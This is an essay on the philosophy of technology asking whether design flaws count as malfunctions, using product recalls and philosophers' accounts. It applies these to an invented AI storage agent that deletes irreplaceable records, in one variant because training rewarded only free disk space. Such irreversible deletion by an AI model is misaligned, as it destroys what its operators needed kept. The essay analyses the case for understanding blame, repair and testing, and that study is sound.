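# Malfunction or design flaw: AI systems that behave dangerously exactly as built

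## What does it mean for a machine to be dangerous when nothing in it is broken?

Sometimes a machine causes harm because a part fails in one copy of a product, and that copy stops behaving as its makers planned. In other cases the design itself is faulty, so every copy has the same danger, and an inspector who takes one apart will find nothing broken. Philosophers of technology disagree about whether "malfunction" covers faulty designs as well as broken parts. Their usual examples are household goods and ordinary software, but the same question arises for AI systems that do damage while running exactly as their developers built them.

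Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, describe a gas range whose oven cooked food properly but scorched the floor underneath because the manufacturer had not installed a heat shield. The importer recalled about 3,600 of these ranges after two reports of scorched floors, according to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) notice *Petters Consumer Brands, LLC Recalls Sunbeam Gas Ranges* (2006). CPSC says the ranges "lack an adequate heat shield", so they may have had one that was too thin. Either way, a brand-new range from the same line would have scorched the same floor, although many owners may never have noticed a problem because only certain flooring materials were at risk.

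Modern water heaters have seals and other components that keep carbon monoxide out of the room, so a leak, as Floridi and colleagues note, typically means that one of those components has stopped working in that particular heater. If a seal has failed, replacing it makes the heater as safe as any other of its model. CPSC (2002) announced a similar recall of 1,220 water heaters that might contain incorrectly made flue baffles, with inspection and replacement as the remedy.

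Real products can have a malfunction and a design flaw at once. Rinnai's *Recalls* page lists about 52,000 wall furnaces in which a gasket can fail and let carbon monoxide into the home, with 11 reports of leaks. Each leak comes from a broken part in one furnace. But if the gasket is prone to fail across a whole product line, someone probably chose the wrong gasket or put it in the wrong place, which is a design flaw.

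### The basic terms

An *artifact* is a thing made on purpose to do something. This is close to the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, which excludes natural objects and by-products, such as the shavings from carving a spoon. Software could also count as an artifact, since the definition does not require a solid object.

The *function* of an artifact is what it is supposed to do, not whatever it happens to do. A telephone that slides away when you use it to hold a door open isn't defective, because holding doors open is not its function.

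A *specification* states what a system must and must not do, and people judge the system correct or incorrect against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives the example of a phone app that filters out annoying calls from call centres. The wish for such an app is only an intention. The specification requires the app to keep a list of call-centre numbers, update it every so many days, check each incoming number against it, and block any that match. The philosopher Raymond Turner describes a specification as having "correctness jurisdiction" over the artifact, meaning that when the two don't match, the artifact normally has to change.

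A system's *design* is the plan for meeting its specification. If a screwdriver's specification is that it turns screws, its design includes the shape of the tip and the material of the handle.

The terms *type* and *token* distinguish a model from its copies. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* gives the example of three Honda Civics, which are three token cars and one type of car.

A *component failure* happens when a part of one machine stops doing what the design requires. For example, a car's starter motor with a few missing teeth usually starts the car, but fails whenever the gap lines up with the flywheel. A *design flaw* is a fault shared by every machine of that type. The fault may lie in the design itself, as when a line of screwdrivers is correctly specified to turn screws but has tips that fit no screw. Or it may be a *specification flaw*, in which the specification asks for the wrong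 thing or omits something needed. Suppose an app is specified to block calls from call centres, and a hospital uses a call centre to remind patients of their appointments. The app blocks the reminders exactly as specified, and the fault is that the specification lacks an exception for them.

The gas range had a design flaw in this broad sense. Whether it also had a specification flaw depends on the manufacturer's specification, which the recall notice does not mention. If the specification required the oven to leave floors undamaged, the design failed to meet it; if it did not cover floor damage, the specification was at fault. Few people need to know which was true of an oven, but in the AI cases below the answer determines what has to change.

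Under the reporting rules that the US regulator CPSC (2019) applies to consumer products, a product made exactly to its design and specifications can still be defective if the design presents a risk of injury. One of CPSC's examples is a kite made of electrically conductive material and long enough to tangle in power lines while remaining within reach from the ground. A dangerous design is not always defective, however. A knife can injure, but its blade is not a defect, because the sharpness that makes it dangerous also makes it useful, and the usefulness outweighs the risk. CPSC also considers other factors, such as how obvious the risk is and how good the warnings are. The rules interpret only the Consumer Product Safety Act and expressly do not extend to other areas of law.

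### The storage agent

In an invented example, a company uses a software agent to manage storage on its servers. The agent must keep each disk below 80 per cent full, and it has permission to delete files. When a disk goes over the limit, the agent deletes files that nobody has opened for a long time until the disk is back under 80 per cent. The deleted files include the only copies of some records. The same loss occurs in three variants of this example, but for a different reason in each.

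In *failed part*, the specification forbids the agent from ever deleting the only copy of a record. The design enforces this rule with a separate service that finds such records and marks them so that the agent will skip them. On one server the marking service has crashed, so these records are unmarked and the agent deletes them, while the same software leaves such records alone on every other server. One could object, with the Rinnai gasket in mind, that a sound design would halt all deletion whenever the marking service is down. That's a fair objection to many real systems, but this example assumes that the crash is the only fault.

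In *missing rule*, nobody wrote a rule about files that have no other copy. The specification requires free disk space but doesn't identify which records the company must keep. The agent does everything the specification requires. Any other instance of the agent, on any other server, would have done the same with the same files.

In *unlearned rule*, the rule is written plainly in the specification. But the agent is a trained model, so its behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to data or reward, not from rules that someone wrote line by line. During training, the developers rewarded only free space. Deleting the only copy of a record therefore never reduced the model's reward, and nothing in training pushed its weights towards sparing such records. Every copy of the model has these weights and therefore deletes the records.

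| | Failed part | Missing rule | Unlearned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a part stopped doing what the design requires? | Yes, on one server | No | No |
| Would other copies delete such records? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the specification forbid the deletion? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the agent meet its specification? | Not on that server | Yes | No |

An engineer who examined the agent after the loss in missing rule or in unlearned rule would find no crashed service, no corrupted file and no difference between this copy and its siblings. "Exactly as built" is true of both. It is tempting to conclude that both agents therefore meet their specifications, and for unlearned rule that is false. The weights can be a perfect copy of what training produced and still break a rule that the developers wrote down, because the developers did not put the rule into the weights themselves. They chose a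 reward, and the weights came out of a process that the written rule never touched. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) likens this position to that of someone drafting a contract: in both cases the goals have to pass into a form that can govern behaviour, and the form may capture only part of them. (Whether the reward, the written rule or both belong to the design of a trained model is a harder question, since such a system can have several layers of specification.)

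A system can also meet its specification and still fail. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues say that a system fails when it does not do what it is intended to do, and that the specification only describes that intention. If a system follows the description exactly and is still unacceptable to its users, the specification is at fault, often because it omits something. By this standard, the agent in the missing rule case fails even though it meets its specification. Avižienis and colleagues acknowledge that failures defined this way become "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise them only from their consequences. The company's managers might well have read the specification the day before the loss and seen nothing wrong with it. Floridi and colleagues would ask instead about misfunction, their word for harm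 that an artifact could have avoided while doing its job, as distinct from dysfunction, in which it does the job worse than people could reasonably expect from an artifact of its type.

People who write about AI risk often classify such cases by misalignment, which divides the variants differently. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a policy paper, treats misalignment as one kind of malfunction and "pure malfunction", in which a system stops functioning as intended without being misaligned, as another. Failed part would presumably be a pure malfunction and unlearned rule a misalignment, so both would count as malfunctions, although one comes from a crash and the other from training. Under the definition in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), behaviour is misaligned if the harm has a cause, present in the system or its training, that the designers would not endorse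 and that the system could in principle predict. If the harm depends on surroundings that the system was never told about, it is a mistake, such as a joke about death made to a user who happens to be at a funeral. Unlearned rule is a misalignment by this definition, since the cause is in the training reward. Missing rule is less clear. The loss looks like a mistake if the agent had no means of discovering that there were no other copies, but one can argue for misalignment if it could have checked. Neither answer depends on whether a rule about only copies was ever written down, which is what one needs to know for several practical purposes.

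### Blame, repair and testing

Blame is the most obvious of these purposes. In the failed-part case, suspicion falls first on whoever was supposed to keep the marking service running. In the missing-rule case, the operators did nothing wrong, and the people to question are those who wrote or approved the specification. It also matters why they left the rule out. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish mistakes, which a developer is unaware of making, from bad decisions, such as a trade-off made to save money. In the unlearned-rule case, the people who wrote the specification did their part, and the people to question are those who chose the reward and released the model.

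American product law makes a related distinction between manufacturing defects and design defects. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, reproduced in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design", however much care the maker took. A cracked seal clearly fits that definition. A model that failed to learn a rule is harder to classify, because it departs from what its developers intended but every copy of it is the same.

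The variants also need different repairs. Restarting the marking service fixes the failed-part variant. In the missing-rule variant, neither a restart nor a fresh installation helps; someone has to write the rule and then change every copy of the agent to follow it. In the unlearned-rule variant, the text already contains the rule, so the developers have to change what training rewards or add a barrier outside the model that blocks the deletion. Floridi and colleagues make a similar point about a camera model that overheats in every copy, which the maker has to recall because repairing individual cameras will not work. Sometimes the only available remedy is to use less of the product. The importer of the gas range went out of business, and the recall notice advised owners to stop using the oven and keep using the stovetop, though CPSC now tells them to discard the whole appliance. A company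 with a faulty storage agent could similarly remove the agent's permission to delete and let it keep reporting full disks.

The missing-rule case causes the most trouble in testing. A *conformance test* checks whether a system satisfies its written specification. In the failed-part case, the agent would pass such a test before release and break the rule months later, so the company needs to monitor the marking service while the system is in use. In the unlearned-rule case, the agent would fail if the tester thought to put a file that has no other copy on the test disk, but a tester who measures only free space repeats the omission made in training. In the missing-rule case, the agent passes every conformance test that anyone could derive from its specification. Floridi and colleagues describe the same problem in ordinary software, where a situation that developers overlook when they write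 the requirements also escapes their normal tests. Once somebody runs into it, the developers fix the program, add the situation to the requirements and write a test for it, but for the storage agent that would happen after the records were gone.

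## Does an artifact with a bad design malfunction?

Philosophical accounts of malfunction usually start from something that doesn't do its job, such as a corkscrew that leaves the cork in the bottle. A bad design can make every copy fail this way. It can also let the artifact do its job but cause harm in the process, like the gas range that cooked dinner and scorched the floor. Most accounts provide an answer to whether the badly designed corkscrew malfunctions, though not the same one, and they are much harder to apply to the range.

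### Failure to do the intended job

Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, offers a definition that she calls an "initial stab". An event is a malfunction of an artifact if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. The event is a failure to perform the artifact's intended function, and that function is physically possible to perform.
2. The event occurs when a competent operator tries to use the artifact for its intended function, under conditions that its makers designed it for.

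The function of a car's brakes is to slow it down. If a driver presses the pedal and the car keeps its speed, the brakes have malfunctioned, whether or not the brakes of other cars work. If every car of a model has brakes that do nothing, they malfunction whenever a driver presses the pedal, so a design flaw can count as a malfunction.

The conditions also exclude several failures. A car that won't start because its tank is empty isn't malfunctioning, since it wasn't designed to run without fuel. Nor is a computer that does nothing useful for a two-year-old, since it lacks a competent operator. Baker also excludes perpetual motion machines, which people tried to build for centuries, and an amulet meant to protect its owner and harm her enemies when she recites the right words. She grants that both have functions, because people made them for a purpose. But no object could ever perform those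 functions, so she doesn't count their failures as malfunctions.

Baker's definition leaves out some of the worst design flaws, such as that of a perpetual motion machine. She tries to explain how these flaws differ from others. If a device explodes after a few seconds because its designer overlooked the pressure of the gas inside, its mechanism did not operate as the designer expected. A perpetual motion machine's mechanism operates as planned, but the plan could never have achieved its aim.

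In Baker's definition, "physically possible" must mean possible for some device or other. If it meant possible for this particular device in its present state, a broken corkscrew couldn't malfunction either, since it can't pull a cork. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, imagines a mad designer who sets out to build a spacecraft from matchsticks. Space flight is possible for some device, so if a trained astronaut tried to launch the result, it would seem to be a malfunctioning spacecraft by Baker's definition. But it is more natural to say that the designer never built a spacecraft.

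### The Ford Pinto

Baker also lists sources of malfunction. A maker may choose the wrong material, such as soft metal for a key, or the material may be bad, such as mortar with too much sand. Another source is damage, as with the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up in 2003 after a puncture during take-off. Baker also includes defective design, and her example is the Ford Pinto, a small American car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could explode when another vehicle hit the car.

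The Pinto is hard to fit into her own definition. The function of a car is to carry people, and Pintos carried people. A burning car no longer carries anybody, so the fire is a malfunction, but for the same reason as a flat tyre, which also ends the journey. By this reasoning, a car that poisoned pedestrians while still carrying its passengers would not be malfunctioning.

A better defence looks at the fuel tank instead of the whole car. The tank's function is to hold fuel, and it fails to do so when it bursts. Whether this is a malfunction then depends on whether the makers designed the tank for conditions that include collisions. If they considered only ordinary driving, a collision falls outside those conditions, just as an empty tank does for the car that won't start. Perversely, the less a manufacturer thinks about crashes, the harder it becomes to call an exploding tank a malfunction.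 One can reply that anyone who designs a car designs it for roads, where collisions happen. The reply is sensible, but Baker's definition mentions only the conditions the designers had in mind, not those they should have had in mind.

Alternatively, one could widen the function and say that a car is supposed to carry people safely. Few people would object to this for cars, but anyone can add "safely" to any function, and then every injury becomes a failure, including a cut from a sharp kitchen knife. Baker's functions are also intended ones, so somebody must have intended the wider function. The manufacturer of the gas range may never have thought about the floor, let alone intended its oven to protect it.

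So as it stands, the definition covers a harmful design only if the harm is also a failure of the artifact, or one of its parts, to do something its makers intended. Floridi and colleagues use a separate word, "misfunction", for harm that an artifact causes while doing its job well.

### Reasons not to use it

Franssen (2006), in *The normativity of artefacts*, defines malfunction by the user's reasons. In his analysis, to call an artifact malfunctioning is to say that its features give a person who wants the result of using that kind of artifact a reason not to use this one for that purpose. For example, a malfunctioning drill has features that give someone who wants a hole a reason not to drill with it.

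The analysis is restricted to K-ing because broken things can have other uses. A burnt-out iron, for example, can still make a fine paperweight. Franssen also speaks of *a* reason, which other reasons may outweigh. A bank robber with a jammed gun has a reason not to rely on it, but he may still use it because threatening people with it could be enough. The analysis also assumes that the circumstances and the user's abilities are suitable. A twelve-year-old has an excellent reason not to drive to school even if nothing is wrong with the car.

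This definition easily covers design flaws. Someone who learns about the Pinto's fuel tank has a reason not to drive a Pinto, even one that has never been in an accident, and it doesn't matter that every other Pinto has the same tank. Franssen observes that when people compare knives, they consider the smoothness of the cut, the effort and whatever else about the outcome seems relevant to them. The scorched floor therefore counts too, since most cooks would consider it relevant.

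But by the same test, a car that burns more petrol than its rivals is malfunctioning, because its fuel consumption is a reason not to use it. Franssen would surely call it a "poor" car, his term for artifacts that compare badly with others of their kind. But his definition contains no threshold at which a poor artifact becomes a malfunctioning one, and he admits that the boundary is vague. He suggests that a computer with a virus is malfunctioning for an owner who knows only the preinstalled software, but works as reliably as ever for one who can remove the virus.

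Franssen is much less willing to say that a whole product line, or type, malfunctions than his definition would allow. He writes that a type can be good or poor, but that malfunctioning in the usual sense of being completely unable to do its job "hardly will" apply to one. If no copy of a supposed corkscrew ever opened a bottle, people would doubt that it was a corkscrew, and it is hard to see how anyone could sell it as one. He once owned a pair of nail scissors that was almost useless because of bad design or manufacture, and he concludes that they were nail scissors, but extremely poor ones.

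Franssen's argument is plausible for products that don't work at all. It is weak for the Pinto or the gas range, which people could buy and use for years because they did their main job. In his terms, they could still be poor types, and he might say so. Design flaws are therefore malfunctions under his definition, but his remarks on types come close to implying the opposite.

Franssen's account also has a gap when the danger is to other people. The reasons in his definition are instrumental, meaning they concern whether the artifact is a good means to what its user wants. He denies any general connection between these and moral reasons, since a malfunctioning artifact need not endanger bystanders more than a working one, and the quality of a knife has nothing to do with whether one should stab the neighbour. A driver who cared nothing for strangers would have no instrumental reason to avoid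 a car that endangered only strangers. Franssen allows a separate moral judgement of artifacts, for example that unleaded petrol is morally better than leaded. On this view, a machine that harms only outsiders could be morally bad without malfunctioning.

### Designs that never worked

An artifact can't fail at a function it doesn't have, so an account of malfunction must also explain where functions come from. In *Technical Functions*, Houkes and Vermaas (2010) set two requirements for a theory of functions that are in tension here. The theory must let an artifact keep its function when it malfunctions, so having a function can't depend on actually working. But there must be some support for saying that the artifact has the function, so wishing it did isn't enough.

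Their solution is a theory about when people have good grounds for ascribing a function. It relies on the idea of a *use plan*, a series of actions for reaching a goal with the help of the artifact. van Eck and Weber (2014), in *Function Ascription and Explanation*, give a later version of the theory, in which a person justifiably treats a capacity as an artifact's function if three things are true:

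- The person believes that the artifact has the capacity, and that the use plan reaches its goal partly because of that capacity.
- The person can justify these beliefs, for instance by engineering calculations, by experience or by what others have reported.
- The person has passed on the plan and these beliefs to others, or has received the plan together with testimony that the designer holds the beliefs.

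The theory requires a justified belief in the capacity, and a justified belief can be false, so a design that never worked may still have had a function. Houkes and Vermaas hold that even a new kind of artifact, such as the first nuclear power plant, has a function straight away. Suppose its engineers had calculated carefully and tested the parts, but the finished plant produced no electricity because of an error nobody could have been expected to spot. They had good grounds for believing that it would generate electricity, so it had that function and failed to perform it. The designer of the matchstick spacecraft, by contrast, has no grounds for believing that it can fly, so the spacecraft has no function to fail at. This seems a better answer than the one that follows from Baker's definition.

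The theory runs into difficulty once people discover the fault. In De Ridder's example, a practical joker removes the microphone from a telephone. Until the owner finds out, he justifiably believes that the phone can carry his voice. Afterwards he no longer believes it, so under a literal reading of the theory he can no longer say that the phone has that function. De Ridder therefore proposes that to ascribe the function, it should be enough to believe that the artifact *should* have the capacity, either because it would have had it without some interference or because of what the designers communicated about it.

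The amendment works well for the phone. But when a design was wrong from the start, there is no joker to blame and the product never worked. Only what the designers told people supports its function, so the product keeps that function because of its manual, even after everyone knows that it doesn't work.

### Is a malfunctioning corkscrew a corkscrew?

Jespersen and Carrara (2013), in *A new logic of technical malfunction*, ask whether a corkscrew that fails to uncork bottles is still a corkscrew. They treat "malfunctioning" as a *modifier*, a word that turns one property into another. It could be *subsective*, so that a malfunctioning corkscrew is a corkscrew, just as a skilful surgeon is a surgeon, or *privative*, so that it is not a corkscrew, just as a forged banknote is not a banknote.

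They use a logic of properties for this because a logic of sets would be too coarse. If every corkscrew in the world broke on the same day, the set of corkscrews and the set of malfunctioning corkscrews would have the same members, assuming broken corkscrews are still corkscrews, but being a corkscrew and being a malfunctioning corkscrew would still be different properties.

The privative reading has stranger consequences for a design flaw than for a single broken corkscrew. If a factory makes ten thousand corkscrews to a design that can't pull a cork, then on this reading it has made no corkscrews. Franssen favours the subsective reading, at least for serious engineering. Many early jet engines exploded or collapsed within seconds of ignition, and he has no doubt that they were jet engines, because their designers had designed them as such. But he doesn't extend this to everything, because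 then a sugar cube could be a malfunctioning aeroplane.

Toyoshima and Jansen (2025), in *Malfunctioning Artifacts*, doubt that one answer fits all artifacts. Whether a smartphone that can't make calls is still a smartphone depends on whether "smartphone" is defined as a kind of telephone. They also point out that both readings assume a malfunctioning corkscrew lacks the capacity to function as a corkscrew. Neither reading therefore helps much with the Pinto, which had the capacity to function as a car.

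### Faults that nobody has noticed yet

In 2018 the philosopher Ludger Jansen distinguished between *having a malfunction* and *being malfunctioning*, and Toyoshima and Jansen repeat his definitions. An object has a malfunction if it has the function of doing something in a certain situation but lacks the capacity to do it there. It is malfunctioning if it is in that situation and doesn't do it. A car with a fuel-soaked spark plug has a malfunction all night in the garage, and it is malfunctioning when someone turns the key in the morning.

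This is useful for design flaws, which often stay hidden until the right circumstances arise. If holding fuel in a collision was one of the functions of the Pinto's tank, every Pinto had a malfunction from the day it left the factory, and only those that caught fire were ever malfunctioning. (The "if" is the same one that troubled Baker's definition.)

It seems that an artifact can have a function without having the capacity to perform it. If a car's function of driving were simply its capacity to drive, a car with a wet spark plug would lose both. It would then have no function to fail at, so malfunction would be impossible.

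Toyoshima and Jansen nevertheless build their own account on capacities. Their example is a lump of clay that a potter shapes and dries so that it can hold liquid. This capacity can be the pot's function because the raw clay lacked it and the potter produced it on purpose. When somebody later intends to use the pot to hold liquid, that intention gives the pot a further property, which it can realize only by exercising the capacity the potter gave it. If the pot still doesn't hold the liquid, it is malfunctioning. In plainer terms, an artifact malfunctions when people want to use it for the purpose its maker had and it doesn't perform.

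Under a parallel definition, a pebble used as a paperweight malfunctions when wind blows the paper away, even though nobody made the pebble for anything. Franssen disagrees about such cases, arguing that a stick that breaks when you try to open a paint tin with it was never a tin opener and so can't be a malfunctioning one.

The account is least convincing when an artifact lacks the capacity to perform its function. Toyoshima and Jansen want to say that a pot with a damaged structure still has its function and fails to perform it, but if the function depends on the structure, severe enough damage should destroy both. They try to soften this problem by allowing functions that depend partly on the artifact's surroundings, though even these require some capacity in the object itself. The problem is worse for a pot made from a recipe so poor that the clay never held liquid. That pot never had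 the capacity, so it apparently has no function that it could fail to perform.

The philosopher Beth Preston calls functions that are impossible to perform "phantom functions". Another philosopher, M. A. Roberts, treats these cases as severe malfunctions. Toyoshima and Jansen, like Baker, don't count them as malfunctions, but they explain the amulet differently. They suggest that it has no function of dispelling evil spirits but has a "placebo capacity" to satisfy a believer's wish for protection.

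### The storage agent

Whether the storage agent malfunctioned depends on what its function is. If its function is only to keep disks below 80 per cent full, it performed that function in all three variants. By Baker's definition, the agent itself then never malfunctioned, even on the server where the marking service crashed, and only the marking service did. The table instead takes the agent's function to be everything the specification requires, which in the failed part and unlearned rule variants includes preserving the only copy of a record.

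| Is the loss of the records a malfunction? | Failed part | Missing rule | Unlearned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | Yes | No | Yes |
| Franssen, by his definition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Houkes and Vermaas, with De Ridder's amendment | Yes | No | Depends on who ascribes the function |
| Jansen in 2018 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Toyoshima and Jansen | Yes | No | No |

(Toyoshima and Jansen confine their account to physical objects and leave software aside, so the last row extends it further than they do. Jespersen and Carrara have no row because their logic describes what follows from calling something malfunctioning, and one needs another account to decide when to call it that.)

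Every account counts the failed part as a malfunction, because the marking service used to work, its makers intended it to work, and it has stopped. Jansen's distinction between having a malfunction and malfunctioning is useful here for timing. The agent on that server has a malfunction from the moment the service crashes, but it isn't malfunctioning until a disk with unmarked records passes 80 per cent. If someone restarts the service before then, no records are lost.

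In the missing rule case, most of the accounts identify no function that the agent failed to perform. The company didn't want to lose its records, but nobody had specifically intended the agent to spare such files or told anyone that it would. The best counterargument is that some intentions are too obvious to write down. If anyone had asked the managers whether the agent might delete the only copy of a contract, they would have said of course not. If such an unspoken expectation can be part of an intended function, then the agent did malfunction on Baker's account, and the Pinto's drivers could likewise claim that not catching fire was part of the car's intended function.

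By Franssen's definition, the agent malfunctions without any such argument, since a company that cares about its records has a reason not to use it to free disk space. But his wider views point the other way. He proposes that saying an artifact *ought* to do something means that one is justified in expecting it to, either because of research and testing or because someone promised it. The company had no such evidence or promise. It could fairly complain that the agent was a poor product, but by Franssen's standards it would have a harder time complaining that the agent was broken.

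The real disagreement is over the unlearned rule case, where the developers wrote the rule down but the trained model never acquired the capacity to follow it. Baker's account counts this as a malfunction, because the written rule is good evidence of what the developers intended and sparing these records is plainly possible, since the agent in the failed part case does it on every other server. Jansen's definitions give the same answer and extend it to copies that have done no harm, so every copy has a malfunction from the day of its release, even on servers whose disks never fill up. Toyoshima and Jansen require a function to rest on a capacity. The weights never provided one, so strictly there is no malfunction. This apparently implies that a developer who trained a model badly enough could never produce a malfunctioning one.

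For Houkes and Vermaas, whether a claim about an artifact's function is justified depends on who makes it. The developers rewarded only free space, and unless they tested the model on records without copies, they had little reason to believe that it would spare them. Their position is fairly close to that of the man with the matchsticks. The company's storage manager, however, read the specification and had no reason to doubt it. Such testimony is enough for a user, so the manager could justifiably say that sparing the records was one of the agent's functions, even though the developers could not. De Ridder's amendment lets the manager keep saying so after the loss, because of what the developers had communicated.

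## Can an artifact malfunction by causing harm while it does its job?

Floridi and colleagues count both dysfunction, where an artifact does its job badly, and misfunction, where it causes avoidable harm as a side effect, as malfunction. The scorching gas range can therefore be malfunctioning even though its oven cooked properly.

### Doing the job badly

In their definition, a token dysfunctions if and only if it is less reliable or less effective in performing its function than one justifiably expects for tokens of its type. Reliability is how often the artifact succeeds, and the starter motor with missing teeth succeeds less often than expected. Effectiveness is how well it succeeds. An old, cracked windscreen wiper is less effective because it still wipes but leaves streaks.

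A single failure doesn't prove dysfunction, because the definition concerns what the artifact is capable of. An anti-aircraft missile in perfect order can miss. It dysfunctions only if it can't hit the sort of target it was designed for. The standard also comes from the type, so a cheap dart gun that often misses is in order if other guns of the same model miss just as often. (One mustn't compare a broken dart gun only with other broken dart guns, or it will pass too.)

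Comparing a product with others of its own type makes design flaws hard to see. Suppose a ballpoint pen writes badly on most kinds of paper because of its design. Floridi and colleagues say that it doesn't dysfunction, because it writes as well as one can expect from that model, but they are also reluctant to say that it functions properly. For a camera model that never takes a picture, they allow a comparison with cameras in general. The camera is normal for its model but not for cameras in general, so the answer depends on the *level of abstraction*, roughly how much detail one puts into the description of the artifact.

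One could object that buyers justifiably expected the pen to write, so every copy falls short. Floridi and colleagues leave a full account of justified expectation for later. But their claim about the pen makes sense only if the expectations that count are those of someone who knows how that model of pen performs, not those of a hopeful customer.

### Doing harm on the side

Misfunction has one definition for tokens and another for types. A token misfunctions if and only if:

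1. Using it produces side effects of some specific kind.
2. Because of those side effects, one has reason not to use it.
3. Other, normal tokens of the same type do not produce side effects of that kind.

A type misfunctions if and only if:

1. Using its tokens typically produces side effects of some specific kind.
2. Because of those side effects, one has reason not to use its tokens.
3. There are in principle other comparable types with the same function that do not produce those side effects.

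Their main example is a film camera that overheats when turned on. It takes good pictures, so it doesn't dysfunction, but it may burn the person holding it. If only one camera does this, it meets the definition of misfunction for tokens, since the heat is a reason not to use it and other cameras of the same model don't overheat. Such cases usually involve a broken part. A squealing car, for example, may have a slipping belt. The belt dysfunctions, but the car misfunctions because it still gets people to work.

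Suppose every camera of that model overheats. There is no normal copy to compare them with, so no single camera misfunctions by the definition for tokens. The model does misfunction by the definition for types, because other models take pictures without burning anybody. With this definition, Floridi and colleagues can fault a design by comparing it with rival designs. Their definition of dysfunction allows that comparison only if one moves to a more general description.

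The real recall behind the example is harder to classify. According to CPSC's *Olympus Expands March Recall of Overheating Infinity Film Cameras* (2006), it covered about 1.2 million cameras of several models with a defect in the flash circuit. A defect in so many cameras suggests a design flaw. But Olympus had received only 21 reports of overheating in the United States, and even the newest cameras were more than ten years old, so perhaps a part was wearing out in some of them.

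Floridi and colleagues take the condition about reasons from Franssen but loosen it. Franssen ties an artifact's qualities to its user's goals, so his definition barely covers harm to strangers. The new definitions require only that "one has reason" not to use the artifact. A moral reason seems to be enough, so a machine that serves its owner perfectly but endangers the neighbours can misfunction.

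### The polluting car

A petrol car produces exhaust fumes that nobody wants and no designer aimed to produce, and they are a reason not to drive. Yet people don't normally say that the car is malfunctioning because of them. Floridi and colleagues need to explain why the oven that scorches the floor is different.

Most ovens don't scorch floors, whereas all the cars they had in mind pollute. They think this difference points in the right direction but isn't the real explanation. If the manufacturer of the bad oven drove its competitors out of business, scorching would become normal, but the ovens would be no better.

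The reason not to use the oven also seems stronger, since few people would knowingly buy an oven that ruins the kitchen floor, while many knowingly buy cars that pollute. But a malfunction doesn't seem to require a decisive reason not to use the artifact. Something is plainly wrong with a car that squeals horribly, even if it is still worth driving.

Floridi and colleagues conclude that the difference is whether the harm is avoidable. Cars don't have to squeal and ovens don't have to scorch floors, and people know this because they have used cars and ovens that don't. But a car that burns petrol always produces some pollution.

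Harm is avoidable in this sense only if a less harmful alternative is available "without extraordinary effort" and is comparable in its utility. A car that runs on a clean fuel is a poor alternative if there is nowhere to refuel it. As long as building the fuel stations would take a huge effort, Floridi and colleagues expect people to accept exhaust fumes as unavoidable.

They also consider two types with the same function and different faults. One oven might scorch the floor, for instance, while another fills the kitchen with smoke. Each avoids the other's fault, so by the letter of the definition both misfunction. Floridi and colleagues say that the proper standard is a third design with neither fault, even if nobody has built it. But such a design may be impossible, if the only way to protect the floor is to send the smoke into the kitchen. It would be odd to say that both ovens misfunction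 if no oven could do better, although the definition's wording permits it.

### Is safety part of the function?

Floridi and colleagues discuss an objection to treating misfunction as a second kind of malfunction, alongside dysfunction. According to the objection, a camera's function is to take pictures without hurting its user. A camera that burns its user fails to do that, so it dysfunctions, and the concept of misfunction is unnecessary.

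They reply that this makes functions impossible to state. A camera also shouldn't interfere with other appliances, make distracting noises, give off smoke or smell foul. Nobody can complete the list, and a function that ends in "and so on" is too vague to use. They propose that an artifact's function is only the good effect that using it should bring about. The requirement that the camera stay cool is a constraint on how it produces that effect.

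Vaesen (2011), in *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program*, had made a similar argument about a far more harmful product. In the 1920s, a Dr Geyser developed the Tricho System, which removed unwanted hair with X-rays. Clients received a four-minute dose to the face, often once a week for several months. The treatment removed the hair but also caused skin cancer, and the US Food and Drug Administration banned the device in the 1940s.

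Vaesen gives two reasons for keeping safety out of the function of such devices. First, the list of things a device shouldn't do is endless. An electric shaver shouldn't electrocute its user, but it also shouldn't roar like an aeroplane or teleport whatever it touches. Second, including safety causes a problem when we compare devices. Suppose a modern razor's function is to remove hair safely. If the Tricho System's function was only to remove hair, each device performs its own function well, and it is hard to say why the razor is better. If the Tricho System's function was also to remove hair safely, it had a function it couldn't perform.

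The argument from comparison is not very convincing. Vaesen finds it awkward to ascribe to a device a function it can't perform, but an account of bad design needs such functions, and Houkes and Vermaas allow them when the designers had good grounds for believing the device could perform them. One can also compare the two devices as hair removers and count the cancer against the one that causes it, whatever their exact functions are. Vaesen himself does something close to this. He thinks a razor can be good or bad with respect to safety, price or durability, and that people consider all of these when they judge an artifact.

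The endless list is a better argument, but it proves less than it seems to. Nobody could list everything a camera is supposed to do, either. The picture should be in focus, the right way up, of whatever was in front of the lens, and ready reasonably soon. Nobody needs the full list, because people know what sort of thing a camera is and can continue the list themselves. They also know that people hold cameras in their hands and against their faces, so the requirement not to burn the user seems to follow from the kind of artifact in the same way.

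For some artifacts, safety is the function. A parachute exists to get a person to the ground alive, and a seal in a water heater exists to keep carbon monoxide out of the room. Safety can therefore be part of a function. The endless list of forbidden effects shows at most that nobody can include all of them in one.

The kind of artifact is a less helpful guide to whether harm counts as a malfunction when the kind is new. People have used cameras for generations, but most have never owned a software agent that deletes files. If the storage agent is called a "storage manager", one could argue that it mustn't destroy what the company is storing. That argument looks weaker if the same program is called a "disk cleaner".

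Treating safety as a constraint avoids some of this trouble, as long as unwritten constraints can bind. They can bind people. For example, someone who hires a painter doesn't have to say that the light switches should stay unpainted. It would be strange if oven buyers could complain about a burnt floor only when the manufacturer had written that floors should not burn. Floridi and colleagues' own example also depends on unwritten constraints, since they call the missing heat shield an oversight and don't claim that the range broke a written rule.

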